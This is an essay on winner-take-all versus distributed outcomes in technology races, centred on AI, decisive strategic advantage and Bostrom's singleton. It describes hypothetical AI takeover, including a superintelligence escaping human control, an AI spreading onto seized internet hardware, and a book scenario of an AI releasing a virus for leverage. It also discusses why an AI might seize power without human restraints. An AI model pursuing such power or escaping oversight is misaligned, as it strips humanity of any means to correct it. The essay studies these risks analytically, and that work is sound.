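# Winner-take-all and distributed outcomes in technology races, and how a leader is displaced

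## What it means to win, to lead and to be displaced

A technology race is a contest in which several actors, usually states or companies, each try to reach a powerful technology first. Most such races determine who earns the profit or the prestige. A few concern technologies that could remake the economy and the balance of power, as the atomic bomb did, and these races could also determine whether the leader ends up in control of everything or power stays divided. In a *winner-take-all outcome*, one actor gains lasting control that no rival or group of rivals can undo. In a *distributed outcome*, several actors keep enough power that none can dictate to all the others. No leader has yet achieved a winner-take-all outcome, and most have eventually lost their lead.

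The main current case is artificial intelligence, where companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. AI that helps with AI research could speed up its own improvement, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Some writers expect that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. After the release of ChatGPT, US policy circles grew more receptive to the belief that the first to reach AGI would seize lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

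### Winning a market, coming first and gaining control

"Winning" a technology race can mean capturing a market, getting to the technology first, or gaining control over everyone else. Any of these can happen without the other two.

Google won the market for web search although several search engines came before it. It gained no power over governments by doing so; in 2024 a US federal court ruled that the company had kept its monopoly illegally. The United States, for its part, was first to the atomic bomb, and its monopoly, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* recalls, lasted just four years. As for control without priority, Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of firearms, and gunpowder was a Chinese invention. (That was control over a region. Nobody has yet had it over the world.)

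The same gaps may appear in AI. A critique of the race metaphor in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI products show few network effects, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, so a first mover may not keep its market. The essay *winning arms races* asks those who want to race what a country would have won if it reached AGI a year or two before its rival and then stood by while others caught up. The rival would now know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry.

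A technology race may also involve more than one contest. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* identifies five between the United States and China, including invention, the use of AI in the economy and in national security organisations, and shaping the AI systems that the rest of the world adopts. By the paper's account, the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI but a much less secure position elsewhere.

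### Four ways a race can come out

No single actor has ever gained permanent control of the world, so this example is hypothetical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who believe in this outcome expect it to happen. In it, a state automates AI research, gains a lead its rivals can't close, uses the results to build weapons that neutralise their defences at little cost, and forcibly stops every other AI programme.

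A lead can also last for decades and stay limited. Since the end of the Cold War the United States has had the world's strongest conventional forces, yet it cannot dictate to Russia or China, which could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said he hopes AI might give democracies a durable advantage of roughly this sort, an "eternal 1991", as quoted by Amadori and colleagues.

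Leadership can also change hands. England tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officials, as the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. By 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain.

The last possibility is a rough balance, with no clear leader or with several powers too strong to subdue. Kokotajlo's example is 1910, when in his judgement any great power could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

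Only permanent control counts as winner-take-all. The four outcomes also differ in how final they are. Balance can later turn into dominance. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a world of several AI powers, kept in balance by treaties, for example, and explicitly allows that one of them may still break out. Permanent control, by definition, cannot end. A forecast that power will stay divided therefore has to hold in every period, while the opposite forecast has to come true only once.

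### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The debate's central term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than the power to destroy, since two nuclear states may each be able to destroy the other without being able to rule it. It also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this point to AI. Very advanced AI might well be decisive against a country that had only today's systems. But rivals will also have advanced by the time the leader has such AI, and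 they may be only one step behind, so it may not give the leader a decisive advantage over them.

The test is more concrete when the rival has nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. According to the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, that threat deters an attack if the victim's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons survive the first attack, and retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An attacker seeking dominance has to defeat at least one of these conditions, perhaps by killing the leadership, finding every submarine and missile launcher, or building defences that stop the weapons that survive.

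Writers have tried to tighten Bostrom's definition. *Scenarios and branch points* uses a strict test, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a more practical one, the ability to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A state that could shut down every foreign laboratory, but could not prevent a last bombing, would pass the practical test but not the strict one.

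Bostrom's term refers to a capacity, which its holder may be too cautious or too scrupulous to use, as Kokotajlo points out in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The usual illustration is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers urged a preventive war, but the idea got no further than a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The illustration is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe, so the United States may never have had the capacity for world domination.

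*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* would include willingness to use a capability in the definition. A pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy, so on this view it gives the democracy no decisive advantage. That is a fair point about particular weapons, but for judging who is dangerous it seems better to keep capacity and will separate, since a new government can suddenly be willing to use a capacity that the previous one would not. The holder of a weapon may not need to attack, because rivals who know about it may back down under threat. A weapon that works only while it is secret can't be used as a threat this way, so its holder benefits only by using it.

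*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the older term, *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, or choose not to. States could also form one by treaty, without anyone winning the race. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, which is a much weaker claim than that the first company or country to build superintelligence will rule the world.

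### How leaders lose their place

*Displacement* is a leader's loss of its position, which happens when rivals overtake the leader, hold it in check or defeat it.

A rival can overtake a leader without hostility, as American and German steelmakers did when they passed Britain's by building more mills. A leader that is held in check may keep its technical edge and lose only its freedom to act on it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and for years it had the smaller arsenal. But as its bombers and then its missiles improved, an American first strike stopped being a realistic option. A country can also be defeated while it is still ahead in important technologies. Germany lost the Second World War even though it was flying jet fighters and firing ballistic missiles in the war's last year.

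Kokotajlo uses Elo ratings from chess to put numbers on the last case. The ratings predict results from the gap between two players' scores, and a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood some 400 points above Poland, and that in 1941 the Axis powers stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. By the chess formula, that gives the rest of the world roughly an 85% chance of winning. The figures are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian, but they illustrate how a state can outclass its neighbours one at a time and still be weaker than all of them together. A leader's precautions against one danger may also not work against another. Secrecy slows down a rival that is trying to copy, but it does little against a coalition that already has more factories and soldiers.

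### Companies, states and AI systems

Arguments about races often switch between companies and countries without notice, and many that hold for one do not hold for the other. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, granted in an exchange with Kokotajlo that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think the same of a company. A company's data centres are on the territory of a state that has police and an army.

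Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a corporation taking over the US government, not going to war with it. The corporation would use lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and perhaps some skulduggery, and he usually supposed that AI systems had already taken over the corporation. If he is right, the relevant obstacle for a company is a government's ability to protect itself against takeover from within, and comparisons of military strength are a poor measure of that.

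AI systems are the most unusual of the three contenders. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy, because the systems will probably have goals of their own. A state could then win the race but lose control of the world to the AI it used to win. Deterrence may not work against such an AI either. A threat to destroy cities restrains a government that needs its cities, but it is much less clear how that threat would affect an AI system that can copy itself.

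The "one actor" may be a coalition. Kokotajlo remarks that a successful coalition is in a sense just another project, and a treaty organisation that ran the only permitted AI programme could hold a decisive advantage on behalf of its members. Whether this would concentrate power depends on who commands the organisation.

### Measuring a lead

The size of a lead depends on how it is measured. A *lead in time* is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current position. A *lead in ideas* is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A third measure is the leader's share of world resources, such as money, factories or computing power, which compares the leader with everyone else combined.

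In a simplified, hypothetical race between one leader and one follower, the follower has to discover everything for itself and has discovered nothing that the leader hasn't.

| | At the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's discoveries | 120 | 310 |
| Follower's discoveries | 100 | 250 |
| Follower's current pace | 10 a year | 60 a year |
| **Lead in ideas** | 20 | 60 |
| **Lead in time** | 2 years | 1 year |
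| **Leader's share of world resources** | 20% | 20% |

The lead has tripled when measured in ideas but halved when measured in time, because the follower now works six times as fast. The leader's share of resources has not changed, so it still faces a world with four times its resources.

No single measure of a lead suits every purpose. Time matters most to a leader that fears being overtaken, and share of resources matters most to one that fears a coalition. It is less clear what a leader needs in order to dominate. One reader of Kokotajlo's *Review* asked whether the ability to dominate is more closely related to the lead in ideas than to the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". Another reader proposed that the threshold is below half of world output, because an AI that controlled more than that could probably win by brute force. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation doing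 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. Nobody has tested these thresholds. A leader might even become dominant through economic growth alone, a possibility the economist Tobias Sytsma calls decisive economic advantage.

The quantities in the invented table would also be hard to observe in practice. AI capabilities can't be counted the way planes and missiles can. Rendall and colleagues warn that rival governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, so much that both enter a war expecting to win.

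### Why the question belongs to catastrophic risk

Permanent control is dangerous mainly because it removes the means of correcting bad rule. Bostrom notes that when a state goes bad today, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. None of these checks works against a bad singleton, which might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. The ruler could be a dictator or a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests. But Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and other problems that a divided world may never solve.

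A contested lead creates dangers before anyone has won. Developers who fear coming second may skimp on safety. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that expects a rival's AI to subjugate it has reason to consider sabotage or even missile strikes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on a role-playing game about AI futures called Intelligence Rising, raises a similar worry that a state that is behind might launch a catastrophic attack once it sees that its adversary is about to deploy transformative AI. The game is weak evidence about what governments would do because its players risk nothing, but the incentive is easy to understand.

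These dangers depend on what the contestants believe, whether or not they are right. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that an actor who expects to win everything may rationally prefer a race to a cooperative deal, though that expectation could be wrong if several actors arrive at about the same time or if spies and independent inventors spread the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice for two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. When both are sure that superintelligence can be built and neither considers catastrophe bad enough to hold back, the laggard races out of desperation and the frontrunner out of confidence. Moderate doubt about whether it can be built makes pausing rational under more conditions. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because a mutual pause then becomes stable at a lower level of fear about losing control.

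## The view that the first to get far enough ahead takes everything

The belief that the winner of an AI race gets everything goes back to an old argument. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, the first to describe an intelligence explosion, noted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be better than people at designing machines. Bostrom turned this idea into an argument about world power in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*.

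The argument has four steps, and each needs its own premise. So someone can accept that AI will speed up its own progress and still doubt that anyone will conquer the world with it.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI research | Each advance makes the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder |
| The leader pulls away | The leader gains more from its head start than rivals gain from copying it |
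| The leader can disarm or outmanoeuvre everyone else | Better AI quickly becomes military or political power, even against nuclear states |
| The leader acts before rivals catch up | Whoever is in control knows about the advantage and is willing to use it |

### How AI could speed up its own progress

Bostrom treats the speed at which an AI system improves as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of making further progress, which he calls *recalcitrance*. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better at research, it contributes more, until its contribution exceeds that of its developers and the rest of the world combined. Bostrom calls this point the *crossover*.

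Growth after the crossover depends on how difficult it is to improve the system. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If progress gets easier as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while people put in a constant effort, so the difficulty must be falling as the system improves. If the difficulty keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. Mathematically, its capability becomes infinite at 18 months, but Bostrom says that physical limits would prevent this. He also says that his numbers are only illustrations and that nobody knows how the difficulty will really change.

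The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the change could be more abrupt in *Hard Takeoff*, part of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change across the whole economy. Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. The physics is the same in a small pile and a large one, but above a certain size each fission causes more than one further fission and the reaction sustains itself. An AI that was already improving itself slowly might cross a similar threshold just by getting more hardware, perhaps by renting it or taking over computers on the internet. Every later improvement to its code would then run on all of that hardware and help it find more improvements. He imagined a successful AI spreading onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

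He expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He didn't think anyone could calculate the path in advance, because discoveries and bottlenecks arrive unevenly and self-improvement magnifies even small irregularities.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI understanding its own workings, which would count against his view, but he thought this unlikely. AI progress since then looks much like that scenario. Researchers have improved language models mainly by training successive generations with more hardware and data, and the models have taken on a large share of the research only recently. This doesn't rule out a later jump, but it is a reason to be less confident that an AI will go from feeble to superhuman in one leap.

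Katja Grace (2014) questioned the first step in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book. People who invest money to get more money usually see steady growth, so why expect an explosion from investing intelligence? One reader answered that redesigning one's own mind is an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. That seems a good answer about the speed of growth. But modern growth didn't all go to one investor, so the argument also needs a reason why the leader's rivals wouldn't grow just as fast.

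### Why a short head start might be enough

Bostrom's reason is about timing. He calls the transition from human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI a *takeoff*. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, a slow one lasts many years or decades, and a moderate one falls in between. To judge whether two projects would be in takeoff at the same time, he looks at how far apart the United States and the Soviet Union were in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

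| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
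| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(Bostrom dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but a gap of 36 months fits the more advanced bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1955.)

Even in the closest of these races, the leader was a month ahead. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week or two, the leader would probably finish that transition before its nearest rival began it. Bostrom considers it "highly unlikely" that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time. In a slow takeoff, several projects would very probably be taking off at once. In a moderate one, there could be one project or several.

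Six cases from one rivalry are weak evidence for a forecast, and Bostrom's other examples vary widely. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions like these may be closer to AI than bombs and rockets are, because they don't need new physical infrastructure. He also expects some gap to remain even if rivals can watch each other closely, since a rival that sees a better approach may still need months to switch to it.

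A moderate takeoff can also produce a single winner if most of the progress comes at the end. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts it six months before its rival. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. By then the rival has been in takeoff for six months, but it is still three months short of its own crossover and depends mainly on human researchers.

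The formula from Bostrom's earlier example shows how the gap opens. Suppose a rival follows the same curve as the leader, six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, and a year later it is about 2.3 times as capable. By the seventeenth month the ratio is almost 8, although the rival is still six months behind. The ratio rises only because growth in the example is faster than exponential. With exponential growth, a rival six months behind would always have the same fraction of the leader's capability, so the head start would last without becoming more decisive.

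The example also leaves out copying. Bostrom agrees that copying helps followers, but he thinks it may help less as the gap grows. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders ahead after falling too far behind. A distant follower may not understand the leader's latest methods, or may lack the systems needed to use them. A leader far enough ahead could also stop leaks and sabotage rival programmes. If the leader is itself an AI, it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

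Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that AI progress would be shared. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AI systems that would trade knowledge and skills and improve together. Yudkowsky thought human-like performance in a field such as biology research would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs too. To him, expecting otherwise was like expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. He was right that general systems would matter more than a collection of specialists. The barrier to exchange looks weaker now, since most leading developers build on the same basic design, the transformer, and can train one model on the output of another.

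The way companies now build AI also makes the fastest scenarios less likely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that writers in the early 2010s often imagined hand-programmed AI that could rewrite itself quickly, without long training. Language models need long training runs, so the paper predicts that their takeoff will last months or years at best. If each new generation takes several months to train, a leader that is six months ahead has time for only one or two generations before its rival begins the same process, and would need a very large gain from each. A system that could learn and improve without retraining from scratch would weaken this objection.

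The argument's critics and supporters most often disagree about speed. *The Manhattan Trap* holds that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if military capability leapt ahead very rapidly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own programmes or interfere before it was complete. Paul Christiano, who doubts that such a leap will happen, agreed in Grace's reading group that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% if something only it had became the world's most valuable resource.

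### From better AI to power over everyone

A leader with vastly better AI still needs a way to defeat countries that have armies and nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In his view, a country that falls behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but one without superintelligence would fall behind on everything.

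According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later. The superhuman AI would produce military dominance by accelerating every field of science and technology. His argument therefore doesn't depend on which weapon would win, only on the assumption that a country with many years' worth of extra research would find one.

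The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, makes a similar claim about an AI that takes control for itself. The book is about AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in *Book Review*, so even a coalition of all the world's governments would be less intelligent than it. In one of the book's scenarios, described in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI releases a virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The scenario is meant to suggest, not as a prediction but as an illustration, that the smartest actor has many ways to win, including some that nobody else has thought of.

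That may well be true, but it's very hard to check, because nobody can estimate the cost or chances of success of a method nobody has thought of. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes looking at known technologies instead. It predicts that early superintelligence will reach the easier inventions first, which are probably things people would otherwise have built in the next 20 to 50 years. It cites as a precedent the novelist H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in 1914 without knowing how they would work.

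The most important known way a leader could take everything is a disarming attack on every other country's nuclear weapons. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, AI-assisted research might help a country find submarines and mobile missile launchers, aim its own missiles precisely enough that an attack would kill few people, and shoot down the missiles that survived. The paper concludes that such an attack becomes feasible if AI makes large structures in space much cheaper and speeds up military research.

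Much of the work needed to meet these conditions would be physical. The leader would have to build the satellites and interceptors, launch them, and connect them to existing forces. A new weapon may also fail the first time it is used in combat, and a satellite programme of that size would be difficult to hide. Most of this work would go faster if AI also ran factories and designed rockets, but it would still take time, and the leader would have to finish it before its rivals had similar AI.

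Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, doubts that even a huge advantage in power would give control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but he judges that it failed in all three. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is a more extreme case. Its inhabitants, who number between a few dozen and a few hundred, have Stone Age technology and have usually met outsiders with violence, although they accepted coconuts from Indian anthropologists in a few peaceful encounters in 1991.

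These examples are better evidence about governing people than about disarming them. American forces defeated the Iraqi army within weeks in 2003 and then failed to build the political order they wanted. A leader in AI might be content to destroy its rivals' weapons and shut down their laboratories, without governing anyone. And no powerful state has wanted North Sentinel badly enough to take it by force, as Mateusz partly concedes. His better point is that people treat two claims as one. An AI that would let a superpower dominate the world may be possible in principle, but that doesn't mean the United States can build one soon enough, and with morally acceptable consequences, to justify racing for it.

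### The pressure to use a lead before it runs out

A leader that could disarm everyone might not have long to decide whether to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares its position with that of the United States before the Soviet Union had the bomb. A country that knows its rival will soon have the same weapon can use its advantage now or accept a long and dangerous standoff. The essay describes superintelligence as a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes", but one that might be easier to use because it could allow a bloodless regime change.

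*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to dominate would use the first method that looked almost certain to work, since its rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one. A cautious developer with good intentions might act in much the same way, out of fear of what others would build. Yudkowsky coined the term *pivotal act* for using an AI with safe goals to stop all competing projects, some of which might produce an AI with dangerous goals.

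People who accept much of this argument disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to get there first, and Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority", as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence under present conditions. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with control of the world in very few hands. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready, according to Axios' *First look*.

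### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a test of the argument's last step came between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The country didn't take over the world, although some influential people wanted it to use its advantage.

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potentially hostile country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner for disarmament, seems for a few years to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war to make it accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly went further, saying of bombing the Russians, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Bostrom notes that von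 Neumann may have said this to impress hawks in Washington.

The American government tried a peaceful route in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have put uranium mining and atomic technology under an international agency, with no veto to protect a great power that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Stalin could also see that the United States and its allies would outvote him in the United Nations, and he rejected the plan. If he had accepted it, the result might have been a singleton created by agreement and limited to atomic weapons.

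One reason historians give for why the United States didn't attack is that it probably couldn't have won in the way the argument requires. According to figures declassified later, it had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early bombs took a large team about two days to assemble, and only a few dozen specially modified bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and might kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

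Grace's readers argued over the same point. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so it might simply have responded to the loss of a few more cities by sending its army across the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's findings support the second reader. The United States had also demobilised most of its wartime army, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union or held western Europe in the meantime.

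American leaders also had moral and political objections to preventive war. NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, rejected it partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and President Truman publicly called it a weapon of dictators. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. A leader that overestimates its remaining lead in this way may let that lead run out without ever deciding to.

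The years of the American nuclear monopoly are weaker evidence for restraint than they appear, because a country that lacks the means to dominate doesn't need much restraint. The years that followed are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways to deliver them to American cities. The Eisenhower administration considered preventive war and rejected it. Even with that lead, American planners had to expect enormous numbers of deaths in the Soviet Union and terrible damage to their allies in Europe. Bostrom argues that a large enough technological lead would reduce such harm. He imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or that could persuade their populations to lay down their arms. No government has faced that temptation, so we can't know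 from history how one would respond.

### Whether an AI would hold back

Bostrom thinks that some of the things that restrain governments might not restrain an AI that held the advantage itself. A state normally won't risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of becoming ten times larger, because the extra territory is worth less to it than what it already has. An AI could be built to value every additional unit of resources equally, and would then find such a gamble attractive. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States would probably have turned down an even chance of world hegemony or destruction during the Cold War, but that an AI with no aversion to risk, no moral rules and a whole universe to gain might accept.

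People also follow moral rules, or settle for results that are good enough, and they know that revolutions often don't turn out as their leaders promised. Bostrom says an AI need not have such rules, and that a superintelligence might see the consequences of seizing power more clearly than people do.

Human conspirators also have to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the rest. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that acted as a single agent would not have this problem.

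Bostrom says an AI could be like this, but he doesn't claim that every AI would be. Developers might manage to give an AI firm limits or a strong aversion to risk. Clearer foresight could also make an AI more cautious, if it foresees that its plan will probably fail. An AI that runs as thousands of copies with different tasks and information may not act as a single agent. Bostrom accepts that people who remain in control of an AI may still have to fear betrayal by one another, although he thinks they might by then have better ways to make binding promises.

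Another objection, from a reader in Grace's group, was that the theory assumes selfish AI. A second reader replied that it doesn't have to, because an AI that cared only about preventing murder and torture, or about protecting society from destruction, could do so more reliably if nobody could overrule it. That seems right for goals that cover the whole world and don't limit how the AI may pursue them. An AI that also cared about leaving decisions to people would have a reason to hold back, so much depends on whether developers can instil that goal.

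An AI without such limits would also have an easier task than a democratic government. Mateusz thinks an AI might be able to take over or wreck civilisation even if no AI could reliably give the United States world dominance in a morally acceptable way. A democratic government has to win without losing its cities or its voters' support, and an AI that cares about neither could use methods the government would never consider.

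## The view that power stays spread among several actors

Many people who expect power to stay divided agree that AI will transform the economy, perhaps very quickly, but doubt that one project could get far enough ahead of the others to control the result. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected computers to run copies of human brains one day, and guessed that the economy would then take between a week and a month to double. But he expected many companies and countries to share in that growth.

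### Why one project might not outproduce the world

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagines UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving its own tools. UberTool would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

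The nearest real example Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team had some of the big insights long before other people, but lacked the small ones.

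An AI project would face the same problem on a larger scale. To take over the world by growing, it would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. If it sold its discoveries, it could use the money to buy other people's, but its rivals would improve too. If it kept them secret, it would have less money for hardware and staff. Hanson also points out that the world has very roughly ten billion people, so an AI that starts with the abilities of one person would have to become about ten billion times as capable to match them all. That takes 33 doublings, and the rest of the world would be improving in the meantime.

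That figure probably overstates the task. A company that has one AI worker can run a million copies if it has enough hardware, which provides 20 of the 33 doublings without any new discovery. Conquerors have also often produced less than the people they conquered, as the Mongols did when they took China.

Hanson leaves open the possibility that one competitor could win everything. He lists conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later ones easier. Leaks, shared technical standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors closer together. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

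In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson estimated a much less than one percent chance that an AI would grow enormously more capable and change its goals without its owners noticing. One of his reasons was that the technology would have to advance in a sudden jump, improve a broad range of abilities, and stay secret within one project for a long time, each of which is rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. They may not be independent, though, because a sudden jump is easier to keep secret than years of gradual progress, which leave more time for leaks. A company or state that used AI to dominate others would also need fewer unlikely events, because its AI wouldn't have to turn against it.

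AI progress since 2008 fits only part of Hanson's view. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have come much closer to it this way than he expected. But he also thought AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, and language models get theirs from enormous amounts of text. Much of that text is available to every developer, which makes it harder for one to leave the others behind.

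Yudkowsky answered Hanson by distinguishing technologies according to how steep progress is.

| Progress | If projects share discoveries | If they keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | Nobody dominates | One project dominates |
| Sudden jumps, or discoveries that are hard to share | One project can dominate | One project can dominate |

Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in AI. Hanson thought this would make AI very different from any earlier technology, so he wanted a strong argument for it. If progress is fast but has no such jumps, the outcome can depend on what people expect. Developers who believe one of them will win everything have a reason to stop sharing, and one of them may then win because the others can no longer copy it.

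### Why the runners-up might be close behind

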